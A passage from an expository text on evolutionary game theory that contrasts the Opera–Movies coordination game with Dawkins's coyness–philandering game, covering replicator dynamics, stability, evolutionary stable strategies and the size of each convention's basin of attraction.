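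The products x\*(1 − x\*) and y\*(1 − y\*) are positive, so λ² has the same sign as (a1 + a2)(b1 + b2). If λ² is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the point is a saddle. In the battle of the sexes, the payoff gaps a1, a2, b1 and b2 are all positive, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle whatever the exact payoffs.

If the sign is negative, λ is imaginary and the state circles the equilibrium. This happens when one population gains by matching and the other by mismatching, as in Dawkins's game. Because the real part of λ is zero, the Jacobian alone can't show that the orbits close. In games with two strategies each, they do close, because a certain quantity stays constant along every path, and the point is a centre. With three strategies each, Hofbauer shows that points with imaginary eigenvalues are usually unstable, although the populations may take a very long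 time to drift away.

Some general statements in the literature hold for only one of these two cases. According to the abstract of Sáez-Martí's *On the asymptotic convergence to mixed equilibria in 2×2 asymmetric games* (1997), mixed equilibria in such games are "stable but not asymptotically stable" under the standard replicator dynamics. This is true of centres, since a population near one stays near it without settling, but not of the battle of the sexes, where the mixed equilibrium is unstable.

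Sáez-Martí then adds players who choose a best reply to current behaviour, and proves that this makes the mixed equilibrium attracting. That result can't extend to coordination games either. When both populations use Opera a little more than in equilibrium, Opera is the best reply for both, so best responders would move play away from the equilibrium faster.

### Why no interior state attracts

The two-by-two formula allows a saddle or a centre but no attractor. In 1983, Ilan Eshel and Ethan Akin published a more general explanation in *Coevolutionary instability of mixed Nash solutions*, which is that the replicator equations for two populations preserve a form of volume. Hofbauer credits the discovery to Akin and gives a shorter proof.

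The proof uses the logarithms of the odds, u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)). In the running example,

du/dt = 5y − 2

dv/dt = 5x − 3.

Neither variable affects its own rate of change, so the flow has zero divergence. By Liouville's theorem, such a flow preserves area. A patch of starting states may stretch and bend as it evolves, but its area in the (u, v) plane never changes. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

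No interior state can attract its whole neighbourhood, because it would have to shrink some patch around it to zero area, and the area of a patch can't change. At the saddle, a small patch stretches by a factor of e^(1.2t) in one direction and shrinks by the same factor in the other, so its area stays the same.

This argument doesn't apply to the conventions because they have no finite position in the (u, v) plane. The odds are infinite at x = 1, so a patch of states can move towards the convention forever while its area in u and v stays the same. Its area in the ordinary shares x and y does shrink. For example, a small patch around x = y = 0.6 later passes close to x = 0.99 and y = 0.96, where its area in x and y is about 1/150 of what it was.

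The argument relies on row players never playing each other. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters by comparing games that differ in who plays whom. The games have two populations with two strategies each, and their payoffs are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

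| Who meets whom | Games with a mixed equilibrium | Games where it is asymptotically stable |
|---|---|---|
| Only members of different populations | 25% | 0% |
| Only members of the same population | 25% | 6.25% |
| Both | 21.6% | 5.4% |

Simulations of a million games for each case confirmed these probabilities. When only members of different populations meet, the signs of the gaps make the mixed equilibrium equally likely to be a saddle or a centre, so about one random game in eight has two stable corners with a saddle between them, as the battle of the sexes does. These figures describe random tables and don't measure how common such games are in life, but comparing the cases shows why the mixed equilibrium can attract only when people also play within their own population. A change in x then affects its own growth rate, so J₁₁ is no longer zero at the equilibrium.

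Whether area is exactly preserved also depends on the form of the replicator equations. John Maynard Smith proposed a version that divides each population's rates of change by its average payoff. Hofbauer notes that this version contracts volume and can turn a centre into an attractor. The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes is still a saddle under this version. Hofbauer shows that, for a wide class of such rules, the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium are a multiple of those of the replicator equations. In the running example, both populations have an average payoff of 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium, so Maynard Smith's version changes the eigenvalues from ±1.2 to ±1.

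### Evolutionary stability when players have roles

Biologists often approach stability through invasion by mutants instead of through differential equations. Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973 for a single population. A strategy is an ESS if it satisfies two conditions against every mutant strategy:

- The mutant earns no more against the resident strategy than the resident strategy earns against itself.
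- If the two tie on that comparison, the resident earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

A mutant that uses only the options in a mixed equilibrium earns the same payoff against it as the equilibrium strategy does, so a mixed ESS must meet the second condition. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that in a game with distinct roles, a mixed equilibrium always fails this condition against some mutant, so any ESS must be pure.

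In the running example, suppose each player is randomly assigned the row or column role, and a strategy specifies what to do in each. Residents follow the mixed equilibrium, choosing Opera with probability 3/5 as row players and 2/5 as column players. A mutant always chooses Opera as a row player but plays like the residents as a column player.

Against a resident, the mutant earns 1.2 in either seat, which ties with the residents. Against another mutant, it earns 1.2 as a row player, because the other mutant behaves normally as a column player. As a column player it earns 0.8, because it faces a row player who always picks Opera. A resident who meets the mutant earns the same amount in each seat, so both average 1.0. The resident therefore never earns more, and the second condition fails. Two row players never meet, so a mutation that affects only the row player's behaviour is never played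 against itself.

That mutant only avoids being driven out, but one that chooses Opera in both seats can invade. Against a resident, it averages 1.2, the same as a resident does. Against another mutant of its kind, it averages 2.5, while a resident averages only 1.3. The only strategies that resist every mutant are choosing Opera in both seats and choosing Movies in both seats. These correspond to the two conventions, so the biological test and the eigenvalue test select the same states in this game.

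Hofbauer describes the absence of interior attractors as the dynamic equivalent of Selten's theorem. The theorem is awkward for theorists who want a definition that can also apply to mixed states, and several have proposed alternatives for two populations. Dubey and colleagues sort the proposals into three groups by what residents must achieve against nearby mutants:

- **The "and" definition:** residents earn more than mutants in both populations.
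- **The "sum" definition:** residents' payoffs, added across the two populations, exceed the mutants'.
- **The "or" definition:** residents earn more than mutants in at least one population.

Every strict equilibrium satisfies all three definitions, so both conventions do. For the mixed equilibrium, suppose the shares move to x\* + p and y\* + q. A row player who still uses the equilibrium mix then earns (a1 + a2)pq less than the row players' new average, and a column player who does so earns (b1 + b2)pq less than the column players' new average. In the running example, both shortfalls are 5pq. If each population shifts five percentage points towards Opera, players who keep the equilibrium mix earn 0.0125 less than their population's average, so the mixed equilibrium fails all three definitions.

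In a cyclic game, a1 + a2 and b1 + b2 have opposite signs. If the residents of one population do worse than the mutants, the residents of the other do better, so the mixed equilibrium can satisfy the "or" definition. It does so only if the definition excludes mutants that appear in just one population, because those always tie with the residents. This equilibrium is a centre, so it does not attract nearby states under the replicator equations. Dubey and colleagues defend the looser reading because the same state may attract under another rule, such as Maynard Smith's.

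The definitions also disagree about pure equilibria that are not strict. Dubey and colleagues give a family of games in which a player's two options pay the same if the other player chooses the first option, while the first option pays more if the other chooses the second. With an advantage of 1 on both sides the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

At (1, 1), everyone chooses the first option and nobody gains by deviating. This state satisfies the "and" definition of evolutionary stability but fails the "sum" definition, and whether it satisfies the "or" definition depends on which mutants that definition allows. Dividing one equation by the other shows that y/x stays constant along each path. A path starting at (0.5, 0.4) therefore leads to (1, 0.8), where all row players choose the first option and column players have no reason to change. Only paths that start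 with x = y reach (1, 1), so the state is not asymptotically stable, even though it satisfies the "and" definition.

In *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024) try to extend evolutionary stability to populations that never settle. They define a stable cycle in discrete time for two populations whose members also interact within their own population, and they weight each payoff by the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population are of different types. They don't extend Selten's definition to cycles in games played only between populations, because any cycle passes through mixed states and his definition excludes those. The conventions in the battle of the sexes are fixed points, so analyzing them doesn't require the new concept.

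### Splitting the game into two symmetric games

When each player has two options, the equilibria are easy to find by hand. Larger games are harder because each population's best replies depend on the other's strategy shares. Tuyls and colleagues simplify the problem by replacing the game with two symmetric single-population games, which they call its counterparts. The first uses only the row player's payoffs, and the second uses only the column player's.

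The table describes the two counterparts of the running example. The first three columns of numbers give a player's payoff, and the last column gives the mixed equilibrium.

| | Both choose Opera | Both choose Movies | Different choices | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First counterpart** | 3 | 2 | 0 | Opera with probability 2/5 |
| **Second counterpart** | 2 | 3 | 0 | Opera with probability 3/5 |

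The single-population game with the row player's payoffs gives the column players' share, y\* = 2/5, and the one with the column player's payoffs gives the row players' share, x\* = 3/5. The shares are swapped because the column players' mix must leave row players indifferent. Row players are indifferent when 3y = 2(1 − y), which is also the indifference condition for a single population with their payoffs.

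Pure equilibria of the two counterparts also combine, provided they use the same option. Opera is an equilibrium of each counterpart, and so is Movies, which gives the two conventions. Pairing Opera from one with Movies from the other would produce a mismatch, so the method excludes such pairs. Tuyls and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies that use the same options is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when each strategy is an equilibrium of its counterpart.

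Their second example gives the column player another option, staying in to hear a concert on the radio.

| | Column player: Opera | Column player: Radio | Column player: Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: Opera** | 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player: Movies** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.55 | 2, 3 |

The method requires both players to have the same number of options, so the row player gets a dummy option that pays both players −1 whatever happens. The counterparts match options by their position in the table, which at first pairs the row player's Movies with the column player's Radio, and the dummy with the column player's Movies. The first counterpart has equilibria at positions one and two, and the second at positions one and three. Only position one appears in both, so this arrangement yields just one equilibrium of the original game, (Opera, Opera).

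Swapping the column player's Radio and Movies and repeating the analysis gives the other equilibria. Position two now means Movies for both players, and both choosing it is an equilibrium of both counterparts. The first counterpart also has a mixed equilibrium with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 on its first two positions, and the second has one with 0.6 and 0.4. Undoing the swap gives the column player's mixed strategy, which is Opera with probability 0.4, Radio with probability 0 and Movies with probability 0.6. The game thus has the same three equilibria as before, and neither player chooses Radio in any of them.

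A quicker argument gives the same answer in this case. A column player who chooses Opera with probability 3/5 and Movies with probability 2/5 has an expected payoff of 1.2 whatever the row player does, while choosing the radio never yields more than 0.55, so the radio is never a best reply. The decomposition is more useful when no such argument is available. Tuyls and colleagues also apply it to a three-by-three game between poker strategies that a learning program had generated, and find a mixed equilibrium in which each player uses two of the three strategies.

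The counterparts do not show how the original populations move. Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that the method works at an equilibrium because each side is then indifferent and stays put, but that it fails elsewhere. In the running example, it can even get the direction wrong. With half of each population at the opera, x rises and y falls in the coupled equations, each at a rate of 0.125. In the counterparts, x falls and y rises at the same rate.

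The stability of strict equilibria carries over from the counterparts to the original game, but the stability of mixed equilibria need not. In the running example, both counterparts have an unstable mixed equilibrium, and neither shows the direction in which the original game's saddle attracts. In a cyclic game, one counterpart has a mixed equilibrium that attracts and the other has one that repels, while the coupled populations in the original game circle a centre.

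## Telling it apart from Dawkins's game of the same name

Dawkins's battle of the sexes, from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), is about how males and females divide the burden of raising offspring. Its mixed equilibrium behaves quite differently from the coordination game's.

### Coyness and philandering

In Dawkins's game, a male is either faithful or a philanderer, and a female is either coy or fast. A coy female insists on a long courtship before mating, and a fast one mates at once. A faithful male courts and then helps raise the offspring. A philanderer does neither, so he never mates with a coy female, and he leaves a fast one to raise the offspring alone.

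Cressman and Křivan (2020) set out Dawkins's numbers in *Reducing courtship time promotes marital bliss*. Each parent gains 15 from having offspring. Raising them subtracts 20, which the parents share equally if the male stays. A long courtship subtracts 3 from each partner's payoff. A faithful male and a coy female therefore get 15 − 10 − 3 = 2 each. The table gives the male's payoff first.

| | Female: coy | Female: fast |
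|---|---|---|
| **Male: faithful** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **Male: philanderer** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one of the two players would do better by switching. If all males are faithful and all females coy, a fast female skips the courtship and gets 5 instead of 2. Once the females are fast, a philanderer gets 15 where a faithful male gets 5. Once the males are philanderers, a coy female gets 0 by refusing to mate, while a fast female gets −5. When all females are coy again, a faithful male gets 2 and a philanderer gets 0, which leads back to the start.

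Let x be the share of males who are faithful and y the share of females who are coy. The payoff gaps are a1 = 2 and a2 = 10 for males, and b1 = −3 and b2 = −5 for females. A negative gap means that a player gains by deviating. The equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(12y − 10)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5 − 8x).

Both brackets are zero when 5/8 of males are faithful and 5/6 of females are coy, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The average payoff is then 2.5 for males and 1.25 for females. About 31% of meetings (3/8 × 5/6) are between a philanderer and a coy female, who do not mate.

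Cressman and Křivan show that, with Dawkins's costs, the cycle occurs only if the benefit of offspring is between 13 and 20. Above 20, the benefit exceeds the costs even for a deserted female, and the population settles on philanderers and fast females. Below 13, the costs of courtship and shared care exceed the benefit for a faithful male, and the population settles on philanderers and coy females. These never mate, so the population dies out. The standard model has no outcome in which every male is faithful and every female coy, a state that Cressman and Křivan call marital bliss.

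According to *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008), Dawkins argued that some species, including gibbons, sticklebacks, ducks and fruit flies, had settled on a fixed pair of strategies instead of cycling.

### Loops around the mixed equilibrium

The eigenvalue formula from the coordination game also works here, but the signs of the gaps change the result:

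λ² = (2 × 10 × (−3) × (−5)) / (12 × (−8)) = −3.125.

The eigenvalues are therefore imaginary, about ±1.77i, and nearby states circle the equilibrium about once every 3.6 units of time. All four corners are saddles that attract along one edge of the square and repel along the next, in the order of the best replies.

In *Coyness, philandering and stable strategies* (1981), Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund identified the quantity that stays constant along every path and so makes the loops close. With Dawkins's payoffs it is

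5 ln x + 3 ln(1 − x) + 10 ln y + 2 ln(1 − y).

All four coefficients are positive, so this quantity has a single peak, at x = 5/8 and y = 5/6, and falls towards the edges of the square. The paths are its contour lines, which form closed loops around the peak. The corresponding quantity for the Opera–Movies game has two positive and two negative coefficients. Its surface is shaped like a mountain pass, and its contour lines lead away from the mixed equilibrium.

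The loops can be wide. If half the males start out faithful and half the females coy, the faithful share x swings between about 21% and 93%, and the coy share y between about 48% and 98%. Their averages over a full loop still equal the equilibrium shares. The odds of a male being faithful grow at the rate 12y − 10 and return to their starting value after each loop, so 12y − 10 must average zero. The time average of y is therefore exactly 5/6, and the same argument gives 5/8 for x. Data pooled over many years could show the equilibrium shares even if the population was hardly ever near them.

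In *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986) compare these equations to the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, in which the two populations also rise and fall in turn. In both models the loops are neutral, meaning that a disturbance moves the system to a neighbouring loop and it does not return to the old one.

### How easily the cycles break

Because the loops are neutral, a slight change to the equations can turn them into spirals. Maynard Smith proposed one such change in 1982, which was to divide by the average payoff plus a constant. This constant, the background fitness, represents success that doesn't depend on the game. With Dawkins's payoffs, the background fitness must be more than 5, because otherwise the divisor for females would be zero or negative when all males were philanderers and all females were fast.

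A simplified version of the game shows the effect of the division. Males get 1 when a faithful male meets a coy female or a philanderer meets a fast one, and −1 otherwise. Females get the opposite. *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* notes that this type of game is also called "matching pennies". The mixed equilibrium now has half the males faithful and half the females coy.

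Suppose 60% of males are faithful (x = 0.6) and 60% of females are coy (y = 0.6). Under the standard equations, x rises away from one half at a rate of 0.096, and y falls towards one half at the same rate. The average payoff is 0.04 for males and −0.04 for females. The adjusted equations divide each rate by that sex's average fitness, which is 2.04 for males and 1.96 for females if background fitness is 2. So x moves away at 0.0471 and y returns at 0.0490. Later in the loop, x falls towards one half while y keeps falling below it. Males are then doing worse than females, so the division slows x less than y. At every stage, the population returning to one half moves relatively faster, which turns the loop into an inward spiral. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer report that the adjusted equation makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable in Dawkins's version too.

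Discrete time has the opposite effect. If both populations update at once, in separate generations, they overshoot the loop, as Euler's method does. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer cite a result of Eshel and Akin that the equilibrium is then always unstable. With Dawkins's payoffs and steps of 0.1 units of time, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 0.01 × 3.125), or about 1.016, so a small disturbance doubles in about 45 steps. If the two populations take turns instead, the cycles persist. In Hofbauer's simulations, the states then seem to lie on smooth closed curves, which he found somewhat surprising because maps of this kind usually produce some chaos.

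Maynard Smith and Hofbauer raised a more basic objection, that the standard equations assume asexual reproduction, which is awkward for a game about mating. In their model, each individual carries two copies of each of two genes. One gene affects only males and has faithful and philandering variants, and the other affects only females and has fast and coy variants. An individual with one copy of each variant plays each strategy half the time. Generations don't overlap, and the payoffs are more symmetric but have the same cyclic structure.

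In this model, the population moves away from the mixed equilibrium and from states in which a variant has disappeared. It approaches a limit cycle, a single loop that attracts the states on either side of it. This has been proved for weak selection. According to the formula derived for the loop, the share of each variant swings between about 16% and 84%. Weaker selection makes the cycle slower but hardly changes its width. In simulations, the limit cycle persisted when selection was stronger in one sex than in the other, and when the genes affected both sexes. As selection becomes very weak, the limit cycle approaches one particular loop of Schuster and Sigmund's equations, so those simpler equations give the right shape but don't determine which of their infinitely many loops a population will follow.

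All these models assume infinite populations. In a finite one, chance moves the population from loop to loop until one strategy disappears from one sex. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert found in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that the average direction of this drift can reverse as population size changes. In *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, Claussen (2007) worked out when this happens, using the simplified payoffs and N individuals of each sex.

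The answer depends on how individuals change strategy. Under pairwise comparison, an individual looks at one other member of its population and is more likely to copy it if its payoff is higher. Claussen proved that the average drift is then outward at every population size, and exactly as strong as it would be with no selection. This holds for a broad class of pairwise rules, including the Fermi rule. Under the Moran process, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness relative to the population's average. In very large populations this process follows the adjusted equation, so selection pulls inward while chance still pushes outward. When selection is weak the two balance at about

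N = 25/w²,

where w is the strength of selection. If w is 0.1, the drift is outward with fewer than about 2,500 individuals of each sex and inward with more. In simulations with w = 0.5, a population of 50 soon lost a strategy, while one of 10,000 spiralled inward and stayed close to the equilibrium for a long time.

These results give little reason to expect neutral cycles in a real population. Both sexes' strategies will probably fluctuate, but whether the fluctuations grow or shrink depends on details of inheritance and imitation that aren't in the payoff table.

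### Why the coordination game is less sensitive

The mixed equilibrium of the Opera–Movies game stays a saddle under Maynard Smith's adjustment because dividing by a positive number can change how fast a population moves but not which way. Populations that left the equilibrium without the adjustment still leave it and don't return.

The adjustment also leaves the directions unchanged in Dawkins's game, but they show only that the state goes around the equilibrium. Whether it returns to the same point depends on the exact balance between the two speeds, which the adjustment upsets.

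Separate generations make little difference to the saddle either. With steps of 0.1, the growing part of a disturbance in the Opera–Movies game is multiplied by 1.12 at each step and the shrinking part by 0.88. Hofbauer mentions two other changes that tend to stabilise a centre: mutation, and players who anticipate how the other side will adjust. A small amount of either pulls the orbits around a centre inward because nothing opposes it, but at the saddle it would have to overcome a growth rate of 1.2.

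The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is therefore unstable under any learning rule that makes options with higher payoffs spread, whereas the stability of Dawkins's equilibrium depends on which learning rule is used.

### What changes when time is a cost

Cressman and Křivan object to the payoff table because it measures offspring, courtship and childcare in the same units and assumes that every encounter takes the same time. In Dawkins's story, however, the philanderer gains by leaving early to look for another mate while the deserted female is still busy with the young.

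In their version, offspring are the only payoff and the costs are time. Individuals may be searching for a mate, in a couple or caring for offspring alone, and fitness is payoff per unit of time. For example, let F and K be the numbers of fast and coy females who are searching, m the rate at which individuals meet and B the benefit of offspring. A philanderer's fitness is mBF. A faithful male can mate with both kinds of female, but he spends time t on care and, with a coy female, a further time c on courtship. His fitness is

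mB(F + K) / (1 + m[tF + (t + c)K]).

The outcome in which nobody mates disappears, because if all males are philanderers, a coy female has no offspring, while a fast one has some, however slowly. Philanderers with fast females are now always a strict equilibrium if the benefit is the same for everyone. This is the only possible outcome if courtship takes at least as much time as a helper saves a female.

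With shorter courtships, a stable mixed equilibrium can also appear. In one set of simulations, a female needed 10 units of time to raise offspring alone and 5 with a partner. When courtship took 4 units, all males ended up philandering and all females fast. When it took 3, the population could settle at a mixture of all four strategies. With still shorter courtships, almost all males in the mixture were faithful and most females were coy, and the population reached it from more starting points. In Dawkins's table, reducing the cost of courtship to zero would also raise the faithful share of males to 100%, but the coy share of females would fall from 5/6 to 2/3.

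A stable mixed state is impossible under the standard two-population equations, because males there have no effect on other males' payoffs. Males do affect each other's payoffs here, because a philanderer leaves a fast female to raise offspring alone, which makes her unavailable to other males for longer.

Population size matters too, because mates are easier to find in a larger population. Cressman and Křivan also tried a version in which care takes equally long with or without a partner, but parents who stay together get a benefit of 1.8 instead of 1. With 10 individuals of each sex and very short courtships, all males were faithful and all females fast. With 60, all males were philanderers. With 100, that outcome was still possible, but so was a stable mixture in which most males were faithful.

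Dawkins's cycles may result partly from his counting costs in payoffs. When Cressman and Křivan counted them in time instead, that change was enough to replace the cycling with one or two stable outcomes. They don't claim to have captured all the complexities of parental care, and they found many of their mixed equilibria numerically.

### Can an oscillation be a stable outcome?

Dubey and colleagues give several examples of the stable cycles they define in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*. In one example, individuals also play within their own population, and the mixed equilibrium at about (0.34, 0.35) is unstable. The populations end up alternating between (0.40, 0.26) and (0.28, 0.42), and they return to this pattern after a small disturbance. Dubey and colleagues prove that any cycle that attracts nearby states satisfies their definition, though some unstable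 cycles do too. They also give an alternative definition based on relative entropy, but it's a weak test because every cycle of two states passes it, stable or not.

This is of little use for Dawkins's game, because members of the same population never play each other in it. Dubey and colleagues searched numerically for repeating cycles in games played only between two populations and found none, though they could not prove that none exist. The loops of the continuous equations are not stable in the usual sense either, because a disturbed population moves to a new loop and stays there.

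One of the examples does have a coordination game between the populations. Within each population, individuals do better by choosing differently from one another. The populations end up in one of two stable cycles, depending on where they start. The cycles depend on the games within each population, because with the coordination game alone, the populations would settle on one of the two matching outcomes.

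### Which game does a paper mean?

The game's name and the citation can both mislead. Chacoma and colleagues cite Luce when they introduce the battle of the sexes, then describe philandering males and coy females, but the courtship model they study is a coordination game. The strategy names are a better clue. Faithful, philandering, coy and fast belong to Dawkins's game, while a choice of outings usually indicates the coordination game.

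The payoff table shows conclusively which game a paper uses. A reader can mark the row player's higher payoff in each column and the column player's higher payoff in each row. If two cells have both marks and the players disagree about which of the two is better, it is the coordination game. If no cell has both marks, the best replies form a cycle and it is Dawkins's game. If only one cell has both marks, the payoffs fit neither game, as happens in Dawkins's story when the benefit of offspring is above 20. The test works whatever order a paper lists the strategies in, which helps because Maynard Smith and Hofbauer put fast females first and Cressman and Křivan put coy ones first.

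## Drawing the boundary between the two conventions

The eigenvalues show that both conventions attract nearby states, but not how far each one's attraction reaches. A curve through the mixed equilibrium, the separatrix, divides the states that lead to Opera from those that lead to Movies. A quantity that stays constant along every path gives this curve without simulation.

### A quantity that stays constant

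Dividing the equation for y by the equation for x removes time and leaves the slope of the path:

dy/dx = y(1 − y)((b1 + b2)x − b2) / [x(1 − x)((a1 + a2)y − a2)].

The variables separate, with everything that contains y on one side and everything that contains x on the other:

((a1 + a2)y − a2) / (y(1 − y)) dy = ((b1 + b2)x − b2) / (x(1 − x)) dx.

The fraction on the right equals −b2/x + b1/(1 − x), and its integral is −b2 ln x − b1 ln(1 − x). The left side works the same way. Collecting the terms gives a quantity that has the same value everywhere on a path:

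H = b2 ln x + b1 ln(1 − x) − a2 ln y − a1 ln(1 − y).

Differentiating H with respect to time confirms this. With P = (a1 + a2)y − a2 and Q = (b1 + b2)x − b2, the two x terms together change at the rate −PQ and the two y terms together at the rate +PQ, so dH/dt = 0.

A state on the separatrix converges to the mixed equilibrium. H is continuous and stays constant along the state's path, so its value on the separatrix equals its value at the equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use this reasoning in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* to find basins in several kinds of game. They start from a general theorem that the boundary of a basin consists of whole paths, so a formula for the paths also gives one for the boundary.

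### The straight boundary of the running example

With the Opera–Movies payoffs,

H = 3 ln x + 2 ln(1 − x) − 2 ln y − 3 ln(1 − y).

At the mixed equilibrium, x = 3/5 and y = 2/5, so the terms cancel and H = 0. They also cancel wherever y = 1 − x, so H is zero on the whole line x + y = 1. To check that no path crosses this line, note that x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are equal on it. The sum x + y therefore changes at the rate

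x(1 − x)(5y − 2 + 5x − 3) = 5x(1 − x)(x + y − 1) = 0.

The separatrix is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so each convention's basin is half the square. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves that the separatrix is this line whenever r = 1 and x\* + y\* = 1. The courtship game of Chacoma, Kuperman and Zanette and the example of Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa both meet these conditions, so they have the same separatrix, although their mixed equilibria lie at different points on it.

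Suppose that 30% of row players and 75% of column players start at the opera, so that x + y = 1.05. The row players' share rises because most column players are at the opera, while the column players' share falls because few row players are. The column players' share has fallen to about 60% when the row players' share passes 60%, which makes Opera the better choice for both. Both shares then rise to 100%.

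Suppose instead that only 65% of column players start at the opera, so that x + y = 0.95. The shares first move in the same directions as before, but the row players' share has reached only about 42% when the column players' share drops below 40%. Movies is then better for both populations, and everyone ends up choosing it. Both turning points are calculated from H. In the first case, H = 0.409 at the start, and setting x = 0.6 and solving for y gives 0.60.

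A start at x = 0.3 and y = 0.7 is on the line, so the shares approach 60% and 40% without reaching them. In practice they wouldn't get that close, because the mixed equilibrium is a saddle and small deviations from the line grow near it. A line has no area, so a state drawn at random from the square has zero probability of being on it. Panageas and Piliouras prove the equivalent result for unstable rest points in a broad class of coordination and congestion games.

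The sign of H alone does not determine the outcome. The first start has H = 0.409, and a start at x = 0.75 and y = 0.3 has H = −0.158, but both are above the line and lead to Opera. Four regions meet at a saddle, and H changes sign from each one to the next.

### When the boundary curves

The boundary is usually curved. Suppose the column player gets 1 at the opera and 4 at the movies, instead of 2 and 3, while the row player's payoffs stay the same. The gaps are a1 = 3, a2 = 2, b1 = 1 and b2 = 4. The mixed equilibrium moves to x\* = 4/5 and y\* = 2/5, and r is still 1.

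We first evaluate H at the mixed equilibrium, which gives ln(64/27), or about 0.863. Setting H equal to this value everywhere and taking exponentials gives

y²(1 − y)³ = (27/64) x⁴(1 − x).

For most values of x, this equation has two solutions for y between 0 and 1. The left side rises until y = 2/5 and then falls, so it takes each value below its peak twice. At x = 0.5 the solutions are 0.70 and 0.145, and only one of them is on the separatrix.

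*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains where the extra solution comes from. In the saddle case, the states with the same constant value as the equilibrium form two curves that cross only at the equilibrium. One is the separatrix, and the other consists of the two paths that leave the equilibrium, one toward each convention. Zhang identifies the separatrix by keeping only the points where one share is above its equilibrium value and the other below, so that (x − x\*)(y − y\*) ≤ 0. The state can't return to the equilibrium from the other points, because both shares keep growing if they start above their equilibrium values and keep shrinking if they start below. At x = 0.5, the row players' share is below 4/5, so y must be above 2/5, which gives y = 0.70.

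Repeating this at other values of x traces the curve. The table gives the share of column players who must start at the opera for the state to be on the boundary.

| Row players at the opera at the start | Boundary when the column player gets 2 and 3 | Boundary when the column player gets 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% |

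The boundary is higher at every point. Zhang proves that this always happens when x\* increases and y\* and r stay the same. Column players now prefer the opera only when more than 80% of row players choose it, so more players must start out choosing the opera for it to become the convention.

The area under the curve is the size of the Movies basin. No simple formula gives y in terms of x, so we integrate numerically and find that the Movies basin covers about 65% of the square and the Opera basin about 35%. As a rough check, the area below the straight lines from (0, 1) to the mixed equilibrium and on to (1, 0) is exactly 0.6. The curve lies above both lines, so the Movies basin must cover more than 60% of the square. Panageas and Piliouras use polygons in this way to bound basins whose boundaries they can't write down.

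### The Stag Hunt as a check

In a few games, such as the Stag Hunt, the whole calculation has an exact answer. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In the version that Panageas and Piliouras use, each gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. Unlike the couple in the battle of the sexes, the hunters agree on which matching outcome is better, but the same equations apply.

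For each hunter, the payoff gap is 5 − 4 = 1 at the stag outcome and 2 − 0 = 2 at the hare outcome. If x and y are the shares that hunt the stag, the mixed equilibrium is at x = y = 2/3, and setting H equal to its value there gives

x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y).

One solution is y = x. Both shares are then on the same side of 2/3, so Zhang's rule discards it. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation, whose solution is the separatrix:

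y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²)).

The area under this curve is (9 + 2√3π)/27, so play converges to hunting hare from about 73.64% of starting states and to hunting stag from the other 26.36%, even though both hunters would be better off with the stag. Before this calculation, theorists knew only that the hare basin covered at least half the square. Programmers can use this game to test code that computes basins.

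*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same two areas for a congestion game, in which players incur costs for the resources they use. Relabelling one player's options gives the two games the same equations.

### Basin sizes as probabilities

Panageas and Piliouras propose predicting the payoff in a game with several equilibria by averaging over them, weighting each by the size of its basin, instead of choosing one. In the running example, each player's weighted average is ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Luce and Raiffa's coin toss gives the same average, but a couple using the coin can alternate over many evenings, whereas a population that settles on a convention stays with it. If the column player's payoffs are changed to 1 and 4, the average is about 2.35 for the row player and 2.96 for the column player.

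They also divide the best possible total payoff by the weighted average total, and call the ratio the average price of anarchy. It is 1 in the running example, because both conventions give the players a total of 5. In the version with the curved boundary, the totals are 4 and 6, and the ratio is about 1.13.

Piliouras and colleagues criticise this ratio, although Piliouras helped to introduce it. In their congestion game, each player's cost is 1 at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse, and the weighted average cost is 1.26 times the best. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost doesn't change the players' behaviour or the basins, but the costs become 0.01 and 1.01, and the average is then about 27 times the best. The ratio grows without limit as the amount subtracted approaches 1. The objection doesn't apply to the basin sizes or to a plain average of payoffs, which shifts by the same constant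 as the payoffs.

The area of a convention's basin equals the probability of reaching that convention only if every starting state in the square is equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras assume this to avoid presuming anything about players' initial beliefs, and they note that any other distribution can be used instead. Changing the distribution does not move the separatrix, but the probability of reaching a convention becomes the total probability of the starting states in its basin.

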